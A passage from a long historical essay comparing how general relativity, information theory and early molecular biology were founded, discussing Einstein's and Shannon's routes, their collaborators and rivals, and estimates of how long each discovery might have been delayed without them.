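Mathematicians had worked out how to use such tables decades earlier. Carl Friedrich Gauss had studied curved surfaces, Bernhard Riemann had extended the idea to more dimensions in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had made it into a practical calculus by 1901. Few physicists knew this work. Einstein moved back to Zurich in 1912 and turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who had become a mathematician there. A classmate later recalled Einstein telling Grossmann, "You must help me, or else I'll go crazy." With Grossmann in the same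 city to help him, Einstein learned the mathematics he needed within months.

While Einstein was developing general relativity, mathematicians still lacked a good way to define "the same direction" at two distant points of a curved space. Blum, Lalli and Renn, in *The Reinvention of General Relativity*, follow the historian John Stachel in attributing most of the awkwardness of Einstein's route to this gap. Levi-Civita, Hermann Weyl and Élie Cartan filled it only after 1915, partly in response to the theory itself.

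### The equations he was looking for

The hardest part was finding the field equations, which fix how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. In modern notation they are

Rᵢⱼ − ½ R gᵢⱼ = (8πG/c⁴) Tᵢⱼ

The right-hand side describes matter. Tᵢⱼ is the energy–momentum tensor, a table of the energy density at a point, the flow of energy and momentum through it, and the pressures and stresses there. For an ordinary star, almost all the effect comes from the energy density, which is the mass density times c², where c is the speed of light. G is Newton's gravitational constant. The factor 8πG/c⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in metric units, so it takes something as heavy as a star to bend light noticeably.

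The left-hand side describes curvature. Rᵢⱼ, the Ricci tensor, comes from how the metric changes from place to place. Roughly, it determines whether a small cloud of freely falling particles starts to shrink or grow. R condenses the Ricci tensor into a single number at each point. Subtracting half of R times the metric makes the left-hand side obey the conservation of energy and momentum automatically, as the right-hand side must. Because i and j each stand for any of the four coordinates, the line contains ten equations.

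These equations are generally covariant, meaning they keep the same form in every coordinate system. Einstein wanted this property from 1912 onwards because he hoped it would extend the principle of relativity from steady motion to all motion.

### The right equations, found and dropped

The evidence for what Einstein and Grossmann tried is a small notebook, which *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) dates to between summer 1912 and spring 1913. Einstein wrote down equations with almost no explanation, so Jürgen Renn, Michel Janssen and several colleagues reconstructed his reasoning line by line and found two strategies. In the physical strategy, Einstein started from requirements such as agreement with Newton's law for weak gravity and generalised cautiously. In the mathematical strategy, he took expressions from Riemann's geometry and tried to get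 sensible physics from them.

The mathematical strategy worked almost at once. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) points out that the notebook has equations strikingly similar to those Einstein published on 4 November 1915. Another page has a weak-field version of the final equations. He dropped them all because he could not see how they would reduce to Newton's law and had trouble reconciling them with the conservation of energy and momentum. The first problem arose partly because he assumed that space stays flat when gravity is weak and constant. A published mathematical identity would have resolved the second, but he did not know of it.

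Einstein fell back on the physical strategy. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which had the curved geometry of the final theory but different field equations, valid only in a limited set of coordinates. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, says that Einstein came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory late in 1912 and estimates that conceptual difficulties delayed the discovery by about three years.

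Einstein then convinced himself that the limitation was unavoidable. His reasoning, the hole argument, concerns a region that contains no matter, called the hole. If the field equations are generally covariant, meaning that they hold in every coordinate system, then one solution can be turned into another by relabeling only the points inside the hole and reading the new numbers as though they were the old labels. The second solution has the same matter outside the hole but a different field inside it. Matter would then not determine the gravitational field, so Einstein rejected all generally covariant equations.

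The argument fails because both solutions describe the same physical situation. A point in an empty region has no identity apart from what happens there, so only coincidences, such as two particles meeting, have physical meaning. Michele Besso, an engineer and old friend of Einstein's, suggested a similar answer in 1913, but Einstein brusquely rejected it. He accepted the idea only in the weeks after he published the final equations.

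A second mistake delayed Einstein more. In the summer of 1913 he and Besso tested whether the *Entwurf* equations hold in rotating coordinates, which they must for the theory to treat the forces of rotation as gravity. Einstein thought they did. In August Besso warned him that they did not, but Einstein ignored the warning and rediscovered the failure himself two years later. One colleague had been enough to find the error, and more colleagues might not have persuaded Einstein to accept it.

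How much of the time after 1912 was wasted is debatable. Einstein wrote in November 1915 that he and Grossmann had already considered the same equations, and suggested that trusting the mathematics would have kept them from going wrong. Janssen and Renn disagree because they think he could interpret the equations only after spending two years developing the *Entwurf* theory with other people. They compare that theory to scaffolding. Their account explains why he recovered so fast once he gave up the old equations. But the two years between Besso's warning and Einstein's own discovery look mostly like a loss, since the failed test might have sent him back to the notebook much earlier.

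### November 1915 and David Hilbert

In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured on the *Entwurf* theory in Göttingen, where the mathematician David Hilbert became interested. Einstein soon found the rotation error. He asked Erwin Finlay Freundlich, a young astronomer in Berlin, for help, writing that his own "mind was in a deep rut", but Freundlich could not find what was wrong. By October Einstein had realized that he had been using the wrong expression for the strength of the gravitational field. With a different one, the discarded equations fitted his physical requirements. He knew that Hilbert was working on the same problem, and he hurried to publish four papers for the Prussian Academy of Sciences.

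- **4 November:** He returned to the equations from the notebook. They held in far more coordinate systems than the *Entwurf* equations, but still not in all.
- **11 November:** He made them fully covariant, at the price of assuming that all matter is ultimately electromagnetic.
- **18 November:** He calculated the motion of Mercury, whose orbit Newton's theory did not quite explain, and obtained the observed value.
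- **25 November:** He added the term that makes the equations valid for any kind of matter.

Einstein finished the Mercury calculation within days because he and Besso had done nearly the same one with the *Entwurf* theory in 1913. Hilbert congratulated him on his speed, and Einstein did not tell him about the earlier calculation.

Hilbert presented his own paper in Göttingen on 20 November, five days before Einstein's last, so for decades many people thought he had reached the field equations first. His paper derived gravity from the single rule that small changes in the field leave a certain total of curvature and matter over space and time unchanged to first order. In 1997 Renn, Stachel and the historian Leo Corry reported that printer's proofs of the paper, dated 6 December, contain extra conditions restricting the coordinates and lack the explicit field equations published in March 1916.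 Part of one sheet of the proofs is missing, so some scholars still dispute what Hilbert had in November, but he had certainly started from Einstein's metric and the problem Einstein was working on.

Hilbert came close to the answer in about five months, which is good evidence of what a strong newcomer can do once someone has stated a problem well. Competition with him also made Einstein hurry, though this probably saved only weeks and led Einstein to publish two versions that he had to correct.

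### Helpers and rivals

Whether "solitary" is the right word depends on what it means. Janssen and Renn name six less famous people who helped Einstein. Grossmann found the mathematics and co-wrote two papers with him. Besso checked calculations, caught the rotation error and asked the question that probably gave Einstein the idea for the hole argument. Friedrich Kottler, a young physicist in Vienna, had extended the treatment of energy and momentum to curved space-time in 1912, and the *Entwurf* theory relied on his result. Gunnar Nordström and Adriaan Fokker helped Einstein compare rival theories. Freundlich supplied astronomical data and went to Crimea to photograph stars during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him.

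Most of these people supplied something Einstein wanted for his own programme, and he worked with one or two at a time. Before Hilbert, nobody else was looking for generally covariant equations of gravity. A strict list of core contributors would include Einstein and Grossmann, and perhaps Kottler and Besso, while a generous list would have about seven names. The strict list for quantum mechanics had about a dozen. Einstein alone chose the question, and for most of the eight years nobody continued the work when he paused.

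Max Planck and Walther Nernst brought Einstein to Berlin in 1914 mainly for what he could do for quantum physics. The leading scientists there were not interested in the *Entwurf* theory, though Hendrik Lorentz and Paul Ehrenfest in Leiden were.

Several other theorists worked on gravity, mostly with a different aim. In January 1912 Max Abraham published a theory that used Einstein's idea that the speed of light varies with gravity. He tried to build this into the mathematics of special relativity, which assumes a constant speed, and he and Einstein argued about it in print that year. Gustav Mie, whose work Hilbert later drew on heavily, hoped in 1912 and 1913 to derive matter from a modified electromagnetism, and he attached a theory of gravity to it. Einstein had started from the fact that all bodies fall at exactly the same rate, but Mie's theory did not require this.

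Nordström, from Finland, developed the best of the alternatives. He kept the flat space-time of special relativity and described gravity with one number at each point. His theory was consistent and simple, but it predicted that light would not bend and that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly in the wrong direction. In 1914 Einstein and Fokker showed that the theory, which Nordström had found without needing the idea of curvature, could also be rewritten in terms of curved space-time. In that form, its field equation sets R, a single number describing curvature, proportional to a single number computed from the energy–momentum tensor. General relativity has ten field equations instead of one, but Nordström's theory in this form already ties curvature to matter.

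### Estimates of the delay

People often say that without Einstein, general relativity would have come decades later. Webb and Dougan (2015) make this claim in *Without Einstein it would have taken decades longer to understand gravity*, without citing a source. They take 1979 as the latest plausible date because astronomers that year found two images of one distant quasar, an extremely bright object whose light had been bent by a galaxy in between. Others online, usually writing from memory, say the theory would have come in the 1970s or taken another century.

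The claim goes back at least to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had used general relativity in 1939 to study collapsing stars. In a lecture in Paris on 13 December 1965, which The New York Review of Books printed the following March, he said of Einstein that "no one but he would have done" general relativity "for a long, long time". He gave no figure, but he argued that only in the last ten years or so had it become clear how "a pedestrian and hard-working physicist" might get there, and even then only because measurements of light bending had ruled out some alternatives. That puts the date at about 1955, forty years after Einstein's papers. The lecture was a tribute, so some generosity is to be expected, but its argument can be checked.

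Oppenheimer was probably thinking of a route through particle physics. In quantum field theory, particles carry forces, and a particle's spin determines how its force behaves. A particle of spin 0 gives a theory like Nordström's, in which light does not bend. Spin 1 gives a force like electricity, in which like charges repel. Gravity attracts everything, including light, which points to a massless particle of spin 2. Such a particle must respond to all energy, including the energy of the gravitational field. Accounting for that energy requires a correction, which carries its own energy and so requires another. The full series of corrections adds up to Einstein's equations.

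Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli set out the theory of a spin-2 field in 1939, and Bryce DeWitt applied it to gravity in his doctoral thesis around 1950. Suraj Gupta, Robert Kraichnan, Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Stanley Deser worked out versions of the argument between the 1950s and 1970. By this route, general relativity could hardly have come before about 1940, and 1950 to 1970 is more likely. Even those dates may be too early, because these physicists knew what they were supposed to find. But they also had little reason to hurry, since general relativity already existed, so the dates may instead be too late.

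How long general relativity would have been delayed without Einstein depends heavily on when we assume he stopped working on it. Hilbert's near miss shows that the delay would have been short if Einstein had stopped late, but it doesn't show this for earlier dates. The figures below are rough estimates.

| If Einstein had stopped in | What others could have built on | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
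| Summer 1915 | The *Entwurf* theory, with Hilbert already working on it | Months to two years |
| Late 1913 | The published *Entwurf* theory and its curved geometry | Several years, partly because of the war |
| 1907, before the equivalence principle | Special relativity and theories like Nordström's | 25 to 50 years |

The last row is the least certain, because a geometer might have found a shorter way, and Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski had both sketched relativistic laws of gravity by 1908. A delay of decades is still believable. Every physicist knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, yet for several years after Einstein published his interpretation of that fact in 1907, almost nobody else built on it. This also suggests that more physicists of the usual kind would have produced more theories like Nordström's.

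### Forty thin years

The theory's later history is a separate test of community size. Observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 made Einstein famous, but few physicists took up his theory. The historian Jean Eisenstaedt called the years from 1925 to 1955 its "low-water mark". Most theorists went into quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, and many of those who still worked on relativity, including Einstein, wanted to replace it with a larger theory.

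The physicist Hubert Goenner doubts that there was a low-water mark. Goenner (2016), in *A Golden Age of General Relativity?*, lists important results from every decade, including expanding universes in the 1920s and collapsing stars in 1939. From two bibliographies he calculates about 12 papers a year between 1925 and 1955 and about 15 a year in the following decade. Because output changed so little, he sees neither a collapse nor a rebirth. But he also reports that the output of physics as a whole doubled about every fifteen years between 1920 and 1960. At that rate, a field whose output stayed level for thirty years would have lost three quarters of its share of physics, so in relative terms his numbers support Eisenstaedt.

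Other counts are much higher. Blum and colleagues report about 1,400 papers between 1948 and 1962, or more than 90 a year, in over two hundred journals and at least six languages. They used a broad list that researchers in the field had compiled, which included related work on gravitation. The spread across journals may matter more than the total. According to *Einsteinian ebbs and flows* in Physics Today, plenty of people worked on the theory between 1920 and 1950, but generally independently. Cosmologists, mathematicians and those trying to combine gravity with quantum theory used the same equations but rarely met.

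Some basic questions took decades to answer. Karl Schwarzschild found the field outside a spherical star in early 1916, and his solution contains what physicists now call a black hole. Wolfgang Rindler and David Finkelstein clarified the boundary beyond which nothing can escape only between 1956 and 1958. For most of that time physicists had the mathematics and data they needed, and a few more people interested in the question might well have settled it in the 1930s.

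### What brought the revival

In 1955 about twenty research centres worked on topics related to general relativity. Many of their leaders met in Bern that July, at a conference that Pauli had seen could attract funding because it was special relativity's fiftieth anniversary. Speakers who tried to summarise the conference could not agree on how to classify the topics. More conferences followed at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1957 and at Royaumont, near Paris, in 1959. In 1962 a new *Bulletin* listed 223 scientists who were active or interested in the field. By 1970 general relativity was one of the most active areas of physics.

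Goenner attributes the revival largely to the general expansion of physics after the war, when governments paid for far more physicists. The US Air Force also supported research on gravity from 1956. Goenner notes that between 1964 and 1970 the number of Americans with doctorates working in astrophysics and relativity rose from 65 to 257, while the number of all physicists with doctorates rose by 60 per cent. But most of that surge came after the community had formed, so the revival may have attracted people as much as they created it.

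Roberto Lalli and colleagues tested the timing of general relativity's revival with a network of 971 people who worked on the theory at some point between 1925 and 1970. Schlattmann and Vogl (2026) report in *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* that most of the network joined into one large connected group between 1959 and 1960. The number of researchers had been rising since 1945, but for about fifteen years they stayed in separate clusters. In 1959 the three largest centred on Hermann Bondi in London, Peter Bergmann in Syracuse and John Wheeler in Princeton. The merger came before the discovery of quasars in 1963, which many people credit with the revival.

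That date depends on what counts as a link. Counting only the joint papers in one large database puts the main change in 1965. A fuller record of joint papers puts it in 1962, and adding other known collaborations puts it in 1960. If two people count as linked whenever they worked at the same institution, the large group starts to form in the early 1950s. The 1960 and 1962 dates are the most believable, because the database misses many papers and working at the same institution does not prove that people talked.

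Schlattmann and Vogl argue that growth alone cannot explain why separate lines of research connected when they did. The sudden merger is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because in a random network one large group appears abruptly once people average more than about one link each, even if links have been accumulating steadily. Postwar growth also made many of the links possible by creating the travelling junior posts and the conferences. Growth in numbers was therefore probably necessary, but it was not enough, because much of the new money and talent could just as easily have gone to other parts of physics, and a larger number of isolated groups would still have missed each other's results.

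The discovery of the equations for a rotating black hole shows what the links added. In 1954 Aleksei Petrov, at the University of Kazan in the Soviet Union, published a way of classifying curved space-times in a local journal. Felix Pirani, who had moved between Pittsburgh, Cambridge, Dublin and London, used it in 1957 to analyse gravitational waves. Roy Kerr then used the classification to find the equations, which he published in 1963. Each step depended on the one before, so three people were enough as long as Pirani heard about Petrov's work.

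## Information theory, 1924–1948

Information theory is the mathematics of how much information a message contains and how fast a channel, such as a telephone line or a radio link, can carry it reliably. Almost all of it goes back to one paper, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Of the five founding theories, it comes closest to being the work of one person, although several engineers published its best-known formula at about the same time.

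### Nyquist and Hartley

In 1924 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T, published a formula for the speed of a telegraph:

speed = K log m

Here m is the number of current strengths the sender can use, and K depends on how many pulses the line carries per second. Going from two strengths to four doubles the speed, because each pulse then carries as much as two did before. Doubling the speed again takes sixteen strengths.

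In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, proposed a measure of information for comparing telegraphs, telephones and television. He ignored what messages mean and treated each one as a series of choices from a fixed set of symbols. The number of possible messages multiplies with each added letter, from 26 for one letter to 676 for two and 17,576 for three, but engineers would want a twenty-letter telegram to count as twice as much information as a ten-letter one. Hartley therefore used the logarithm of the number of possible messages, which is n log s for n choices among s symbols. He also found that the information a system can carry is proportional to the time available and to the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the system transmits. Hartley's work was the first clear statement of the general problem, so the wait for the founding theory lasted twenty years, from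 1928 to 1948.

Price (1984), a communication engineer, recorded a conversation in which Shannon said Hartley had left out noise, probability and the best way to encode a message. Noise is any random disturbance on the channel. Without it, a single pulse could carry unlimited information, because the sender could always add more current strengths.

Hartley and Nyquist had some reason to leave noise out, because the main problem on early lines was that the signal faded. Noise became a serious limit only when engineers began using powerful amplifiers, which boost the noise along with the signal. In the 1930s Edwin Armstrong showed that FM radio could suppress noise by using more bandwidth, and Alec Reeves invented pulse-code modulation, which turns speech into numbers and sends them as on-off pulses. Shannon opened his paper by saying that such methods had increased interest in a general theory.

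### Shannon's nine years

On 16 February 1939 Shannon, then a 22-year-old graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to his mentor Vannevar Bush that "off and on" he had been working on the general properties of systems for sending "intelligence", the engineers' word for information. He had read Hartley's paper some years earlier. His degrees were for other work: a master's thesis that applied logic to telephone switching circuits, and a doctorate in theoretical genetics.

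Shannon spent the academic year 1940–41 on a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he began to treat messages as the output of a random process. By 1941, according to a note in Price, he had worked out how to encode such messages for a channel without noise, which is a large part of the theory he published in 1948.

Shannon joined Bell Labs in the summer of 1941 and worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and on cryptography. According to Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, one of his tasks was to check that nobody could break the encryption of a secret telephone link between Washington and London. He worked on information theory at home, sometimes at night. Shannon told Price that information theory came first and that cryptography was a way of "legitimatizing" it, although many people have supposed that the theory grew out of the cryptography. In a footnote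 to a classified 1945 report on cryptography, he promised a later memorandum on the transmission of information, which supports his account. He copied parts of the report word for word into the 1948 paper.

Shannon said his ideas were most developed between about 1943 and 1945, and he blamed the late publication on laziness. According to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*, when his colleague John Pierce told him he should write something up, he reportedly replied, "What does 'should' mean?" But laziness was probably not the only reason. In 1947 Shannon asked Brockway McMillan, a mathematician in the next office, to help him prove a theorem about reliable communication, and McMillan could not follow what Shannon wanted proved. The most important part of the theory may therefore have been unfinished until a year before it appeared.

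Shannon developed the theory over nine years, counting from his letter to Bush. For four of those years, war work took up most of his working hours, though it also exposed him to cryptography and to an influential report by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener on separating signals from noise.

### One author and a telephone monopoly

The profession was large (AT&T alone employed thousands of engineers), but hardly anyone in it worked on the general problem. Pierce later wrote that after Hartley and Nyquist the theory took "a prolonged and comfortable rest". Guizzo reports that universities had only two textbooks on communication engineering. Perhaps ten authors were active between 1928 and 1948, nearly all of them in the last few years of that period. There was one core contributor, if Nyquist's and Hartley's work is treated as already available.

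AT&T ran almost the whole American telephone system, and its telephone income paid for Bell Labs, along with military contracts during the war. Members of the mathematics department advised the engineers but could also pursue their own questions. Shannon usually kept his door closed and seldom discussed information theory in detail. Bell Labs gave him a salary, freedom, and daily contact with work on telephones, television and secret codes, but he got little help with the theory itself.

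### Entropy

Shannon pictured every communication system as the same chain. A source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, the signal crosses a noisy channel, and a receiver reconstructs the message for its destination. To measure what the source produces, he generalised Hartley's formula to choices that are not equally likely:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th symbol, and the sum runs over all the symbols. Shannon called H the entropy, after a similar formula in physics, and measured it in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has 0.88 bits, because its results are easier to guess.

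Entropy also limits how far a message can be compressed. Suppose a source produces four symbols with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Labels of equal length would need two binary digits per symbol, but the labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 need only 1.75 on average. This equals the entropy, so no code can do better. English letters chosen at random would need about 4.7 bits each, but real text needs only about 1 bit per letter because each letter is partly predictable from the ones before.

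### Capacity and the coding theorem

The capacity of a channel is the most information that can get through it:

C = max [H(x) − H_y(x)]

H(x) is the receiver's uncertainty about what the sender transmitted before anything arrives, and H_y(x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The capacity is the maximum of H(x) − H_y(x) over all the ways of choosing what to send. For example, a line that flips 11 per cent of binary digits at random has a capacity of half a bit per digit.

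Engineers at the time knew two main ways to reduce errors, which were to transmit with more power or to repeat the message. On a line that gets 11 per cent of digits wrong, sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3.4 per cent, but it also cuts the speed to a third. Further repetition removes more errors but drives the speed towards zero.

Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem showed that this sacrifice is unnecessary. For any speed below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the user likes, but no code can do this above capacity. The example line allows almost perfect communication at any speed below one half, whereas sending everything three times limits the speed to one third.

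His proof did not construct a good code. Take blocks of 1,000 digits on the same line, where noise will flip about 110 digits in each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, and roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ of them differ from the received block by about that much. Now pick 2⁴⁰⁰ blocks at random to serve as the code, which is enough to send 400 bits per block. The expected number of wrong codewords among the plausible ones is about

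2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁵⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

so the receiver will almost never confuse the right codeword with another. With 2⁶⁰⁰ codewords the same sum gives 2¹⁰⁰ wrong candidates, and decoding is hopeless. The boundary is at 2⁵⁰⁰, which is the capacity. Some blocks suffer unusually many flips, but these become rarer as the blocks get longer. If codes chosen at random are this good on average, at least one of them must be good. Shannon did not have to say which.

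### A telephone line

For a channel with random noise spread evenly over its frequencies, the capacity works out as

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

MathWorld's *Shannon-Hartley Theorem* defines the terms: the bandwidth (W here) is in hertz, S is the average power of the signal, N is the average power of the noise in that band, and C is in bits per second. A telephone conversation needs a bandwidth of about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, as on a good line, the capacity is

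3,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 29,900 bits per second

Doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth helps much more, raising the capacity to about 54,000 bits per second even though it lets in twice as much noise.

Engineers could use the formula at once to measure how far a given system was from the best possible one. But it covers only one kind of channel, and it means little without the theorem. The theorem establishes that, for any channel with a known pattern of noise, a good enough code can approach the speed C with almost no errors. It also showed that whether a message will fit depends on two numbers, one for the source and one for the channel, whether the message is speech, text or pictures. Finding the codes that Shannon had proved must exist was an obvious next problem, so the new field had what Kuhn expected of a paradigm, an achievement that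 left plenty of work to do.

### The formula's other discoverers

Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, collected other versions of the capacity formula from around 1948.

| Author | Earliest date | In print | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Tuller, MIT | Spring 1946, by his own account | Thesis 1948, article 1949 | Counting levels |
| C. W. Earp | October 1946, by his own account | June 1948 | Counting levels |
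| André Clavier | November 1947, in a talk | December 1948 | Counting levels |
| Jacques Laplume | April 1948 | April 1948 | Counting levels |
| Stanford Goldman | May 1948 | May 1948 | Counting levels |
| Norbert Wiener, MIT | 1948 | 1948 | Probability |

Goldman is a doubtful case, because he wrote that he first learned of the equation from Tuller. I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* puts the number of other discoverers at seven. The seventh may be an H. Sullivan, whom Shannon mentioned without giving a reference.

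Most of them used the same short argument. If the receiver cannot notice changes smaller than the noise, a signal of amplitude A with noise of amplitude Δ has about 1 + A/Δ distinguishable levels, and each pulse carries log₂(1 + A/Δ) bits. A channel of bandwidth W carries 2W independent pulses per second. On the telephone line above, this gives about 30,200 bits per second, only 1 per cent more than Shannon's figure. Rioul and Magossi show that this formula and Shannon's agree exactly for one idealised kind of noise. But the level-counting argument does not show that a code could reach the rate it gives without errors when the noise is sometimes larger than usual.

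Wiener came closer to Shannon's theory. He measured information with probabilities, much as Shannon did, and derived the formula from that measure, but he was interested in filtering noise out of a signal that had already arrived. Robert Fano, who taught information theory at MIT, credited Wiener with seeing that information is statistical. He credited Shannon with seeing that it is discrete, which led Shannon to coding. *This is IT* (Rioul, 2018) adds that Wiener never posed a precise communication problem.

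Entropy as a measure of information had several discoverers too. The British mathematician Alan Turing devised a similar measure while breaking German codes during the war. He met Shannon at Bell Labs in early 1943, but Shannon told Price that they had talked about brains and computing machines and that Turing never mentioned his measure.

### How long would the theorem have taken?

Without Shannon, the formula would have appeared with almost no delay. Laplume published his version in April 1948, six months before the second part of Shannon's paper, which contains the formula. The dispute is about the coding theorem, which nobody else is known to have been close to finding.

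johnswentworth, who put Shannon first on his LessWrong list, thinks that nobody came nearer to the core ideas in the twenty years after Nyquist and Hartley. Robert McEliece, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, likewise thought that the times were not ripe. Sergio Verdú, another information theorist, noted that by 1948 various researchers had recognised the need for a theory relating speed, reliability, bandwidth and noise.

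A LessWrong writer defending Shannon's originality compares his theory with the transistor, which Bell Labs produced in 1947. Everyone in the business wanted a replacement for the vacuum tube, and the inventors worried that another laboratory, such as the semiconductor group at Purdue University, would patent one first. Nobody was competing with Shannon to prove the coding theorem. Engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of equipment, and that noise always reduced either accuracy or speed, so few of them saw a problem to solve. The comparison is a good one because both advances came from Bell Labs in the same period. More physicists would probably have produced the transistor sooner, but it is hard to believe that having more telephone engineers would have led to the theorem.

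Still, perhaps only seven of the twenty years were a period of normal research in which others could have developed the theory. Before the mid-1930s, engineers had little reason to think about trading bandwidth against noise. From 1939 to 1945, many of the people who might have done so were doing war work, much of it secret.

Error-correcting codes might also have led someone to information theory. Richard Hamming, at Bell Labs, devised the first efficient ones in the late 1940s because faults kept stopping his computer jobs. One LessWrong commenter argues that other computer engineers would have thought of them soon enough. They probably would have, but a code that corrects one wrong digit in seven gives little reason to expect that errors can be made arbitrarily rare at a fixed transmission rate. Hamming's work is also poor evidence of what would have happened without Shannon, because the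 two worked alongside each other and Shannon's 1948 paper already includes one of Hamming's codes.

A delay of five to fifteen years for the theorem seems a reasonable guess. By the late 1950s digital computers and space probes would have given many more people a reason to study errors in long strings of digits, and Wiener's probabilities were already in print.

### The bandwagon

Many people worked on information theory after 1948, so its later history is a second test of community size. Fano began teaching a graduate course on the subject at MIT in 1951 and challenged his students to improve on Shannon's proofs. One of them, David Huffman, found the most compact way to encode symbols one at a time. Another, Amiel Feinstein, gave a more rigorous proof of the coding theorem in 1954. By the mid-1960s others had filled most of the gaps in Shannon's reasoning, and some people were calling the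 field dead. The problems were well posed, many people could work on them at once, and the work went quickly.

Many of the newcomers were psychologists, linguists, economists and biologists who applied the theory in their own fields. In a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", Shannon complained that the theory had been "sold, if not oversold", and asked for a few good papers instead of many half-finished ones. David Slepian, a colleague from Bell Labs, later judged that most of the attempts to apply it in other fields had produced only illusory results.

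### Waiting for the codes

Engineers did not have practical codes that came close to capacity until the 1990s, because decoding was difficult. A random code with blocks of 1,000 digits works well in principle, but in the example above, a receiver that compares each block with every codeword must make 2⁴⁰⁰ comparisons. Engineers needed codes that were structured enough to decode quickly but random enough to perform well.

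Robert Gallager described such codes at MIT around 1960. In his low-density parity-check codes, each check tests whether a small group of digits adds up to an even number. The decoder starts with a guess about every digit, then uses each check to adjust the guesses for the digits in its group. It repeats this until every group has an even sum. Because each check involves only a few digits, the work grows roughly in proportion to the block's length.

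Computers then were far too big and slow to do this inside a radio or telephone. The first complete use of coding on a spacecraft came in 1968, when NASA launched Pioneer 9. Guizzo reports that a simpler code let its signal reach 40 per cent farther. Most coding theorists worked on algebraic codes, which took less computing and were easier to analyse. These seemed good enough, and Gallager's codes were largely forgotten.

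In 1993 a French group including Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. I'MTech dates the work to 1991, 43 years after Shannon's paper. The group's receiver used two simple decoders that passed estimates back and forth, and it needed less than 20 per cent more power than Shannon's theoretical minimum. Experienced coding theorists doubted the results until others reproduced them. A few years later David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes and found they performed almost as well as turbo codes.

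Hardware explains much of this wait, but probably not the last ten or fifteen years. By the early 1980s compact disc players contained error-correcting chips, and spacecraft ground stations could have used much larger computers. Michael Tanner extended Gallager's codes in 1981, but few people noticed. Guizzo estimates that thousands of theorists and engineers spent those decades looking for better codes, but hardly any of them went back to Gallager's.

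## Early molecular biology, 1935–1966

Molecular biology explains heredity and other workings of the cell by the structure of large molecules, mainly DNA and proteins. DNA is a long chain carrying four kinds of chemical units called bases, and their order in a gene determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. In 1935 biologists could map genes along chromosomes but did not know what genes were made of or how they were copied. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA, and by 1966 biochemists had worked out the code that links bases to amino acids. The field's early community grew more deliberately than those of the other four founding theories, because one of its founders set out to recruit and train people.

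### From physics to bacterial viruses

Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist who had studied in Göttingen and worked with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Bohr suspected that biologists might face a limit like the one in atomic physics, so that nobody could observe an animal as a living thing and track its molecules at the same time. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993), this idea turned Delbrück towards biology. In Berlin he started a private discussion group of five or six theoretical physicists and then invited biologists to join.

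The group's main product was a 1935 paper on mutation by Delbrück, the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation researcher Karl Zimmer. Delbrück proposed that a gene is a molecule whose atoms sit in unusually stable positions. Ordinary heat would almost never dislodge them, but X-rays could, and the change would be a mutation. Physicists and chemists could work on the problem in this form, so 1935 is a reasonable start for the eighteen-year wait for the double helix.

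The paper came out in an obscure Göttingen journal, and Delbrück joked that it had received "a funeral first class". But Salvador Luria, a young doctor bored with medicine, read it in Rome a few years later, according to the Genetics Society of America's blog, Genes to Genomes. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger made the paper the centre of his short book *What Is Life?*, which drew many physicists into biology.

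Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn the genetics of fruit flies but found the jargon too difficult. A biologist there, Emory Ellis, showed him bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. One phage enters a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. Each phage makes a clear spot on a plate of bacteria, so a researcher can count them without a microscope. Delbrück called this "beyond my wildest dreams of doing simple experiments on something like atoms in biology".

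Phage research had nearly died out by then. Macfarlane Burnet had moved to other work, Martin Schlesinger had died in 1936, and neither had left students to continue. Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year with Delbrück. At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Luria, who had fled to New York. Luria later recalled that they were "probably the only two people" who saw phage as a way into molecular biology.

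### The fluctuation test

When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria survive, and their descendants are resistant too. Some biologists thought that contact with the virus made the survivors resistant. Others thought that the survivors had mutated earlier and the virus merely killed the rest. Nobody could look for the mutants beforehand, because the only test for resistance was to add the virus.

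In 1943 Luria thought of comparing many small cultures, each started from a few sensitive bacteria. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the number of survivors varies from culture to culture only by luck. The variance of that number (its average squared distance from the mean) should then be about equal to the mean.

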